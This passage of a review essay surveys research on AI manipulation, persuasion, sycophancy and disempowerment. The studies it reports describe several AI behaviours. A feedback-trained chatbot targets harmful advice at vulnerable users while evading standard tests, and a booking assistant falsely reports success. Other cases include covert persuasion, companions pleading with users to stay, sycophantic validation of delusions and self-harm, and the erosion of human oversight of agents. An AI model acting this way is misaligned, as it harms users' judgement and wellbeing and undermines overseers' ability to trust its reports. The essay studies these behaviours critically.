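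The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from their background details and gave everyone else appropriate advice. With so few users affected, standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) showed no difference from the original model.

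Filtering the training data helped in some settings but backfired in others. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Because the researchers designed the users' bad feedback, the experiment shows how manipulation can arise, but not how often it does in real products. An app that rewarded its companion for longer conversations could plausibly produce the pleading goodbye. A plea that drew one more reply would count as a success, so training would make pleas more common even if no employee wrote one.

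This is a problem for definitions that require manipulation to be deliberate. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It is unclear whether that amounts to an intention, since the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. A definition based on carelessness avoids this question, because it is met if training rewarded users' approval regardless of whether they had good reason to give it.

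More recent models behave better on some related tests. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for risky behaviours, including flattery, claims to have feelings, and "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted. They used 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real chats. Grok-3 broke their rules in 67.3% of checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, did so in 13.8%. These aren't rates for everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that had led older models to break the rules. They also argue that models learn to manufacture intimacy because users reward it, but they tested only finished models, so they can't show that training on feedback caused the behaviour.

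### Measuring manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure process and outcome separately. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards that favoured one option. Others discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions also called for manipulative techniques, while the other prohibited deceiving people or inventing facts.

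To measure the process, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not.

The researchers recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they would act on their choice, for example by donating part of their bonus. Both versions of the model were often more effective than the cards, especially on investments. Telling the model to manipulate usually made no significant difference, but it did increase some changes of belief about investments and supplements.

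Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of mind, and disparaging other groups with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Still, they fit the weak effect of the needy goodbye and suggest that the number of manipulative phrases predicts influence poorly. The outcome measure also doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, since someone who changed their mind may have responded to a good argument in the same conversation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call it "persuasive efficacy".

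### How persuasive is AI?

The evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger than the evidence that it manipulates them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations. On UK policy questions, AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test of fundraising for Save the Children, AI increased donations by about 21p out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 7p.

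AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The total number of claims predicted changes of opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up. Simon's definition requires reasons that people can inspect, but few people can check 37 claims in a chat of about 14 minutes. A fast, fluent argument with a lot of evidence may look like respectable persuasion, yet it can become hard to tell apart from manipulation even if nobody intends to deceive. A slower, accurate argument would be much easier to defend, though these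 results suggest it would also be less effective.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They randomly divided 3,160 people who had already used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other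 two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

The covert version moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could easily be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

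This doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, before it had time to fade. But the rarity of mentions can't fully explain the covert chatbot's smaller effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

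People with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that to have a larger effect, a company would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, which would make the persuasion easier to detect.

Persuasive power is a poor measure of manipulation, because in this experiment the more persuasive method was also the less manipulative one. The open conversation changed many minds, and people could easily tell its purpose. The covert chatbot hid its purpose and barely changed people's views, but if manipulation is hidden influence, they were still wronged.

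Other evidence also suggests that AI can persuade people but has limited reach. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI models outperformed standard campaign adverts in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues there is no sign of comparable effects outside such studies. Simon thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention.

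AI companions have more opportunities to influence users. A political chatbot has to wait for someone to mention jobs or the economy, whereas people bring their quarrels, worries and loneliness to a companion unprompted. Users also said goodbye in 11% to 23% of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, and more often in long ones. The weak effect of covert political arguments is therefore little reassurance that a companion won't influence whether someone leaves a partner or logs off for the night.

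### Can a transcript show manipulation?

Suppose two people say goodbye to an AI companion, and it replies to both with the same plea to stay. One finds the plea funny and stays to tease the companion, while the other stays because they can't bear to upset it. Their transcripts could be almost identical. If manipulation means bypassing someone's reasoning, a sceptic could object that nobody can identify it from the text alone, and that researchers who count manipulative replies are measuring a style of writing.

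The objection is strong against claims about what happened to one person but weaker against claims about the process, because part of what makes a message manipulative is visible in its text. An app that invents a need in order to keep someone talking has misrepresented something, regardless of who reads the message. Other techniques take more judgement to assess. An accurate warning about a medicine can be frightening, so a reviewer who finds an appeal to fear has to decide whether the fear is justified.

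Experiments can reveal causes that a transcript can't. In the conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues found that instructing the model to be accurate made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that much of its influence had depended on misleading claims, an inference that didn't require knowing what any one participant was thinking. De Freitas and colleagues instead asked people how they had felt when the companion replied. This is more direct, but it assumes that people know why they stayed.

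Comparing transcripts also helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion. A single reply from the therapy chatbot might look like nothing more than bad advice, but sending it the same message from two users with different backgrounds would reveal that it treated vulnerable people differently. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could similarly detect covert political persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same prompts have become more political. If an auditor said goodbye to an app a thousand times and found that it pleaded mostly with users who seemed lonely to stay, that would be good evidence that the product is manipulative, but it would not show whether any particular user stayed because of the plea.

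## How can an AI conversation distort a person's own judgement?

An AI conversation can distort someone's judgement even if nobody is trying to manipulate them. Often the person asks for a verdict or a script, the chatbot supplies one, and the person acts on it. In the largest study of this problem, fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk, but about one in twelve conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk.

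### Beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person towards any of these conditions. A mistaken belief the person already had doesn't make the conversation disempowering unless the conversation makes that belief worse.

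Their main example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species. The person could then reason well and still support a project they would otherwise have opposed. Or they might know the facts and care about the forest, but unknowingly give in to pressure during the conversation to put economic needs first. Or they might know the facts and stay true to their values, but run short of time and ask the AI to draft a public comment, which then fails to express their view.

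An error in the opposite direction, such as mistaking scrubland for a precious forest, would count just as much, so the framework doesn't favour either decision about the site.

A change in values is the hardest of these distortions to detect, because the person will sincerely report holding the new view. It is also hard to define. Someone who learns how many local people are out of work may come to care more about jobs, and few would call that a loss of their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues think that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI therefore risks disempowering users when it substitutes its judgement for theirs, even if its advice is good. But they offer no direct test of whether someone discovered a value or was pressured into it.

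The word "situational" means the framework covers only how people perceive, evaluate and respond to their circumstances, whatever those are. For example, a prisoner with very little freedom can still understand their position and act on their values. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, is a separate and more permanent problem.

### Why losing a skill or deferring may do no harm

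Under this framework, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act accordingly. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still do all three. However, someone who can no longer tell a weak argument from a strong one is more exposed to false beliefs. A person can also be disempowered without losing any skill. For example, the person who submitted the wrong comment about the forest had the skill to write a better one.

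Sharma and colleagues also judge deference by its results, because people can defer to others without being harmed. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which somebody else has authority. A patient who takes a doctor's advice on trust may end up with accurate beliefs and a treatment that suits their values. Sharma and colleagues warn, however, that deference can create potential for harm, especially without informed consent or safeguards.

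### Potential and actual disempowerment

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation will distort the user's judgement. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. Because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands their own health, the potential for disempowerment always exists. It becomes actual only if the doctor acts against the patient's interests as the patient sees them. In a conversation with an AI, signs of actual disempowerment include the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

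The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors", which don't disempower anyone by themselves but may make it more likely:

- authority projection, where the user treats the AI as a superior guide, in extreme cases addressing it as "Master"
- attachment, such as treating the AI as a romantic partner, which might lead someone to put pleasing it ahead of their own interests
- reliance and dependency, where the user needs the AI to get through the day
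- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or isolation

The framework holds that deference can be harmless, but the researchers define potential for distorted values and actions largely by delegation. In a severe case, a user systematically outsources moral judgement or hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The rates for values and actions are therefore best read as rates of heavy delegation, some of which may suit the person well.

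### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They took place between 12 and 19 December 2025, and the analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
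2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential and each amplifying factor. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs of actual disempowerment.
3. Opus 4.5 wrote structured summaries of what the user and the AI had done.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

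These are the approximate rates, from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe vulnerability, at about 1 in 300, was more common than severe disempowerment potential of any kind. This potential generally rose with the severity of each amplifying factor, though this is a correlation.

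Rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (the figure is nearer 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary). The rate was roughly 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, but below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations.

A small rate can still produce a large number. The severe rate for beliefs is 0.076%, and Sharma and colleagues apply it to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

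100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

The same assumption gives about 300,000 conversations a day with a severely vulnerable user. Both figures measure risk, and one person can have several conversations, so neither is a count of people harmed. The calculation also applies Claude's rate to a hypothetical product. Other chatbots have different personalities and attract different users, so their rates could be considerably higher or lower.

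The rates are also imprecise. Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The screening model missed just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. A model reading a transcript also can't check whether a user's neighbour is really watching them or whether a partner is really abusive.

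The signs of actual disempowerment are more disturbing than the rates. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most kept believing. Others sent messages Claude had drafted to partners, exes or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider their estimates a lower bound because they saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message and never came back to say so. But they could have overcounted some cases, since people also regret honest messages that go badly.

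Users asked for most of this help and rarely objected to what they got. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgement, with Claude going along instead of redirecting them. "Distortion" is therefore a contestable word for many of the flagged conversations, since a person who wants help wording a difficult message has made a choice. Some users regretted that choice, but nobody interviewed the others to find out whether they were satisfied a month later.

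The findings are also difficult for others to check. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers have to rely on analyses that AI companies choose to publish, or on public datasets that over-represent casual use. In a pilot programme, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude data.

### How agreement changes people's minds

Sycophancy was the most common way conversations threatened to distort beliefs, and outright invention was rare. In one pattern, users took everyday events, such as a technical glitch or activity on social media, as signs of surveillance, and Claude responded with words like "CONFIRMED". The users treated this as proof and made a bigger claim, which Claude also endorsed.

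Conversations about values usually didn't escalate this way. People repeatedly asked for verdicts on the same situation, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side.

Researchers can't tell from conversation logs whether an AI's agreement changed anyone's mind, but they can test this in experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI model or a non-sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in a separate experiment, where 804 people read an AI's response to an invented dilemma.

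A possible reason is that the sycophantic model's responses mentioned the other person less often and took less account of their point of view. The researchers measured people's intentions right after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how many apologies the model prevented. But the model was no more flattering than commercial ones of the time. In the same project, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

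An assistant's agreement seems to matter less when the subject is less personal. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, whether the assistant was instructed to agree with them or to put accuracy first. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, discussing a ban on single-use plastics is unlikely to threaten people's self-image as much as discussing a quarrel in which they may have behaved badly.

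### Why training may reward agreement

Developers often train chatbots partly on people's ratings. A common method is to build a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would like best, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. But a rating usually reflects how a reply felt at the time. Advice to apologise to a sister, for example, may annoy someone when they first read it and prove useful months later, after the ratings have been collected.

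Sharma and colleagues tested for this problem with a second dataset of more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the baseline, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. Approval fell below the baseline when there were signs that users had actually acted or judged against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above the baseline.

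These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Naveed and Fain's experiment helps fill this gap because it randomly assigned people to different versions of an AI. Under pressure to change its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version, but people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. However, they didn't prefer the deliberately sycophantic versions to the default. Users may therefore rate an AI higher for some agreement, but not for ever more of it.

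*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that a model can learn to treat sympathy for someone's feelings as agreement with their beliefs if raters reward affirmation. A frightened user needs the sympathy but may take it as confirmation that the danger is real.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users in small-scale tests had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the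 update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

Ratings don't always have such a strong effect. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's standard preference models on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the preference model choose the best. If the model had favoured disempowering replies, choosing from a larger number should have produced more of them, but the rate barely changed, so the model neither made the problem much worse nor solved it.

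Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship scenarios that imitated this pressure. When made to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because so much else had changed between the two models.

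Less sycophancy won't solve the whole problem, because a chatbot can disagree with someone frankly and still write their break-up message for them.

In the thumbs data, disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from around June 2025, just after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued over several months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, since the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or the mix of ratings may have changed, because complaints about basic mistakes take up a smaller share of the feedback as models make fewer of them. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

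### Conversations with delusional users

At the extreme, a chatbot may agree with someone who is losing touch with reality. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for cases in which people develop delusions (fixed false beliefs) during long conversations with chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has yet established a causal link.

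*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (the paper also gives a figure of more than 80%). The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2%.

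When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of cases, and they encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violent thoughts: 17% of cases in one place and a third in others.

At least three explanations fit these logs. The chatbots may have caused the delusions. The users may have been falling ill anyway, and the chatbots echoed their beliefs. Or the chatbots may have supplied the subject matter of the delusions without causing the illness, as radio and television did for earlier generations of patients.

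Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to study who was influencing whom. Their statistical model estimates how much a delusional message raises the chance that later messages will be delusional, and how quickly that influence fades:

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
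| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots had a weaker effect on users that lasted longer. The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. After a chatbot sent a delusional message, the odds that its next message would also be delusional roughly tripled on average.

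The method tests whether a chatbot's messages help predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. This doesn't establish that the chatbot's messages caused the user's. For example, a user may hint at a belief, then state it openly after the chatbot spells it out. The chatbot's message would predict the user's even if the user had been about to say the same thing. Every log also came from someone who showed signs of delusion, so the study can't show how many people have similar conversations and stay well.

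*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm, about half from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only 5.9% of the 185 reports mentioned an existing psychotic disorder, though a short report could easily leave one out.

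The reports came through the Human Line Project, a support group that also supplied chat logs to Moore and Mehta's team, so the studies aren't fully independent. Everyone who filled in the form already linked the harm to a chatbot, and Morrin and colleagues say the reports can't support conclusions about prevalence or cause. Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. GPT-4o's sycophantic update came out that April but was available for only a few days, so it can't by itself account for six months of cases.

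Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who always updates their beliefs rationally. Sycophancy could still make this user dangerously confident in a false idea, even if the chatbot never stated a falsehood and the user knew that it might be sycophantic. A chatbot might mislead with true statements by mentioning only the facts that support a theory. The results suggest that people don't have to be gullible or ill to be at risk. The simulation can isolate sycophancy as a cause, but only for simulated people, so it can't show what happened to any particular patient.

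*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Individual cases often have another possible explanation. For example, the title of *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* indicates that a drug set off the psychosis, although the chatbot supported the patient's delusions. A direct experiment would be unethical. But a chatbot that tells a frightened person their persecutors are real has still failed them, even if they were already ill when they asked.

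## Can individual losses add up to gradual disempowerment?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people. The main argument for this risk depends on how much institutions need people, so it could hold even if every user of AI stayed skilled, sceptical and well informed. Researchers have proposed ways in which individual losses of skill or judgement could contribute, but nobody has shown this happening across a whole society.

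### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast their scenario with the more familiar one in which AI systems suddenly seize power. Their argument has five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't run without human labour, thought and consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more roles.
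3. Competition pushes organisations to use the substitute. A firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty may lose its customers to one that doesn't.
4. As institutions need people less, the pressure to serve them weakens.
5. Losses in one system weaken people's position in the others, until the loss of influence is effectively irreversible.

The argument relies on a distinction between explicit and implicit controls. Explicit controls are actions people take to steer a system, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit controls exist because the system depends on people, whether or not anyone is trying to steer it. A government that needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated even when no election is near.

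| System | Explicit control | Implicit control | How AI could weaken them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Consumers choose what to buy | Firms need workers, who can strike or leave | AI does the work and makes business decisions, and people without wages have less to spend |
| Culture | People choose what to read, watch and believe | Stories, ideas and customs need people to create them and pass them on | AI produces much of the material and may exploit people's weaknesses |
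| State | Citizens vote and protest | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and AI runs the administration |

If a government raises most of its revenue by taxing wages, neglecting schools eventually lowers workers' earnings and its own revenue. If it mostly taxes AI profits instead, bad schools cost it very little. Citizens can still vote, but the government has one fewer reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give the government unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for citizens to organise. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to shape politics and the news.

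Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to be deceived, dependent or deskilled. A translator who checks every AI output, keeps practising and never confides in a chatbot still loses bargaining power once clients decide that AI translation is good enough. This can happen even when the AI does exactly what its owner wants, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't solve the problem.

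Individual losses could also occur without gradual disempowerment. A country whose citizens could no longer do fractions and spent their evenings with AI companions could remain a working democracy, as long as its economy still needed their labour and their votes still counted. Evidence of deskilling or emotional dependence is therefore not evidence of gradual disempowerment. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments on skill and persistence as cognitive evidence for the hypothesis, but we can learn very little about who controls an economy from people skipping a few maths problems after losing an assistant.

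### When people with AI outcompete people without it

Sharma and colleagues propose one way individual losses could matter. They argue that people will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with AI working on its own. If those human-AI teams do faster or better work while expressing distorted values, the distortion could spread because the teams outcompete others.

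Suppose two firms write policy reports for local councils. One starts drafting with AI and finishes in a quarter of the time. Its staff also stop thinking hard about what each report should recommend, so the reports begin to reflect priorities that the staff would have rejected if they had thought about them. Councils may still prefer the faster, cheaper firm, and its rival then has to copy it or close. Nobody has lost a job to an autonomous AI at this point, but decisions about housing and transport have started to drift from what anyone involved values.

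The distortions could change a society only if they pointed in roughly the same direction, since scattered errors might largely cancel out. A shared direction is plausible if most firms use the same few models. Customers would also have to overlook the distortions or accept them in exchange for a lower price.

The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is only weak evidence that individual losses add up to gradual disempowerment, because risky delegation was much more common in personal matters than in software development, where firms compete. A badly judged break-up message, for example, can change two people's lives, but it doesn't give any company a competitive advantage.

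Sharma and colleagues also describe how losses can compound within one life. If someone takes a job because of a distorted judgement, the colleagues, commitments and options that come with it will shape their next decision. The researchers compare this to people who "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. This is a serious harm, but it doesn't by itself weaken anyone else's influence.

### The irony of automation

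Skill loss could matter more when it affects the people who are supposed to supervise AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators practise less, and know less about what an automated system is doing, as the system becomes able to do more. They are then least prepared to step in when the system fails and their help is most needed.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and may ask a user to approve some of them. A programmer might read the first few requests carefully and then approve the next hundred almost automatically. If the agent later makes a serious mistake, the programmer has to find it in code they neither wrote nor properly read.

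Training could make this worse. A tired overseer may approve any plan that reads smoothly, and training on those approvals would favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it. Some of their evidence for cognitive decline comes from the small brain-activity study of essay writing, which can't show lasting damage.

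An organisation could lose its ability to supervise AI without being careless. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that knows skills fade and decides how much practice to pay for. They compare a less informative automated checker with a better one:

| | Less informative checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
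| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the better checker, human skill adds so little on an ordinary day that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. It starts retraining staff as soon as the checker fails, and the gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten model time periods. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace. The better checker can still lower the organisation's total expected costs, so letting staff lose some skill may be sensible if failures are rare and minor. It would be much less sensible at a power station, where a failure could harm people outside the organisation.

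Loss of skill is probably the clearest way that individual losses could weaken control over institutions. A ministry could keep its legal right to overrule an AI system after its last competent official had retired, but nobody would know when or how to use it. Losing skill in only a few critical jobs would be enough to cause this, so surveys of ordinary users could easily miss it.

### When dependence feeds on itself

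A small model can illustrate the difference between dependence that settles at a stable level and dependence that keeps growing. Suppose that each day a person loses a fraction *d* of their current skill by delegating work, while practice restores a fraction *g* of the gap between their current skill and their peak. If *s* is skill as a share of the peak, it stops changing when the loss equals the gain:

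*d* × *s* = *g* × (1 − *s*), so *s* = *g* / (*g* + *d*)

*The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example that fits this rule. With a daily loss of 3% and practice of 1%, skill settles at 25% of its peak. Someone who began at their peak would have 47% left after 30 days, while a beginner would climb towards the same 25%. The person ends up much less skilled than they could be, but the decline stops, and doubling the practice would partly reverse it by raising the final level to 40%.

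This model assumes that people delegate the same amount however their skill changes. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop that assumption. In their model, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse. Skill runs from 0 to 1 for both the person and the AI. Doing a task improves the person's skill, and delegating it lets the skill decay.

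If the share of tasks delegated, *p*, stays fixed, skill again settles at one level:

*s* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning. When Δ is 2, a person who always delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and one who always delegates half ends up at 0.33.

Once people adjust how much they delegate, the model has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation. Where people start determines which one they approach. The table follows three learners through the equations, using Huang and Vishnoi's default settings except for the stronger AI in the last row:

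| Learner's starting skill | Tasks delegated at the start | AI's skill | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.5 | Delegation rises to about 25%, but the learner overtakes the AI, stops delegating and approaches full skill |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.5 | Skill rises to about 0.43, then falls towards zero as delegation approaches 100% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.7 | The learner never permanently escapes reliance, and skill eventually falls towards zero |

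The learner in the second row improves at first, so an early test would suggest that the AI was helping. But delegation grows too quickly for the learner to catch up with the AI, and each loss of skill then leads to more delegation. In the third row, a better AI makes a previously safe habit unsafe because the learner must improve more to overtake it.

The model produces extreme outcomes because it assumes that learners respond only to immediate results. Real people may also practise because they enjoy a skill, expect an exam or have an employer who requires it. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe general patterns, not to predict how any particular person will behave.

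In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulate human capability and find that it collapses once AI reaches roughly 85% of expert human performance, a level they calculate GPT-4 had already passed in March 2023. The evidence for this threshold is thin. They estimated how fast skills fade from a single result in each of four fields, including the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. Their main test uses internet adoption to explain maths scores in 15 countries, although many other things affect those scores.

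They also report that making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves "92% more capability" than in their baseline simulation, which does not mean that people keep 92% of their skill.

AI could also improve people's skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows for both decline and improvement, and describes irreversible decline caused by AI as a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

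Even if one of these models were right about individuals, it would cover only part of the argument about society. Widespread dependence would make it harder to return to human labour, since employers might find nobody able to do the work. But the models don't include elections, wages or the reasons a government has to look after its citizens.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. For example, people who see their influence shrinking may strike, sue, boycott products or form new parties. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology makes new things possible but people decide whether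 to do them.

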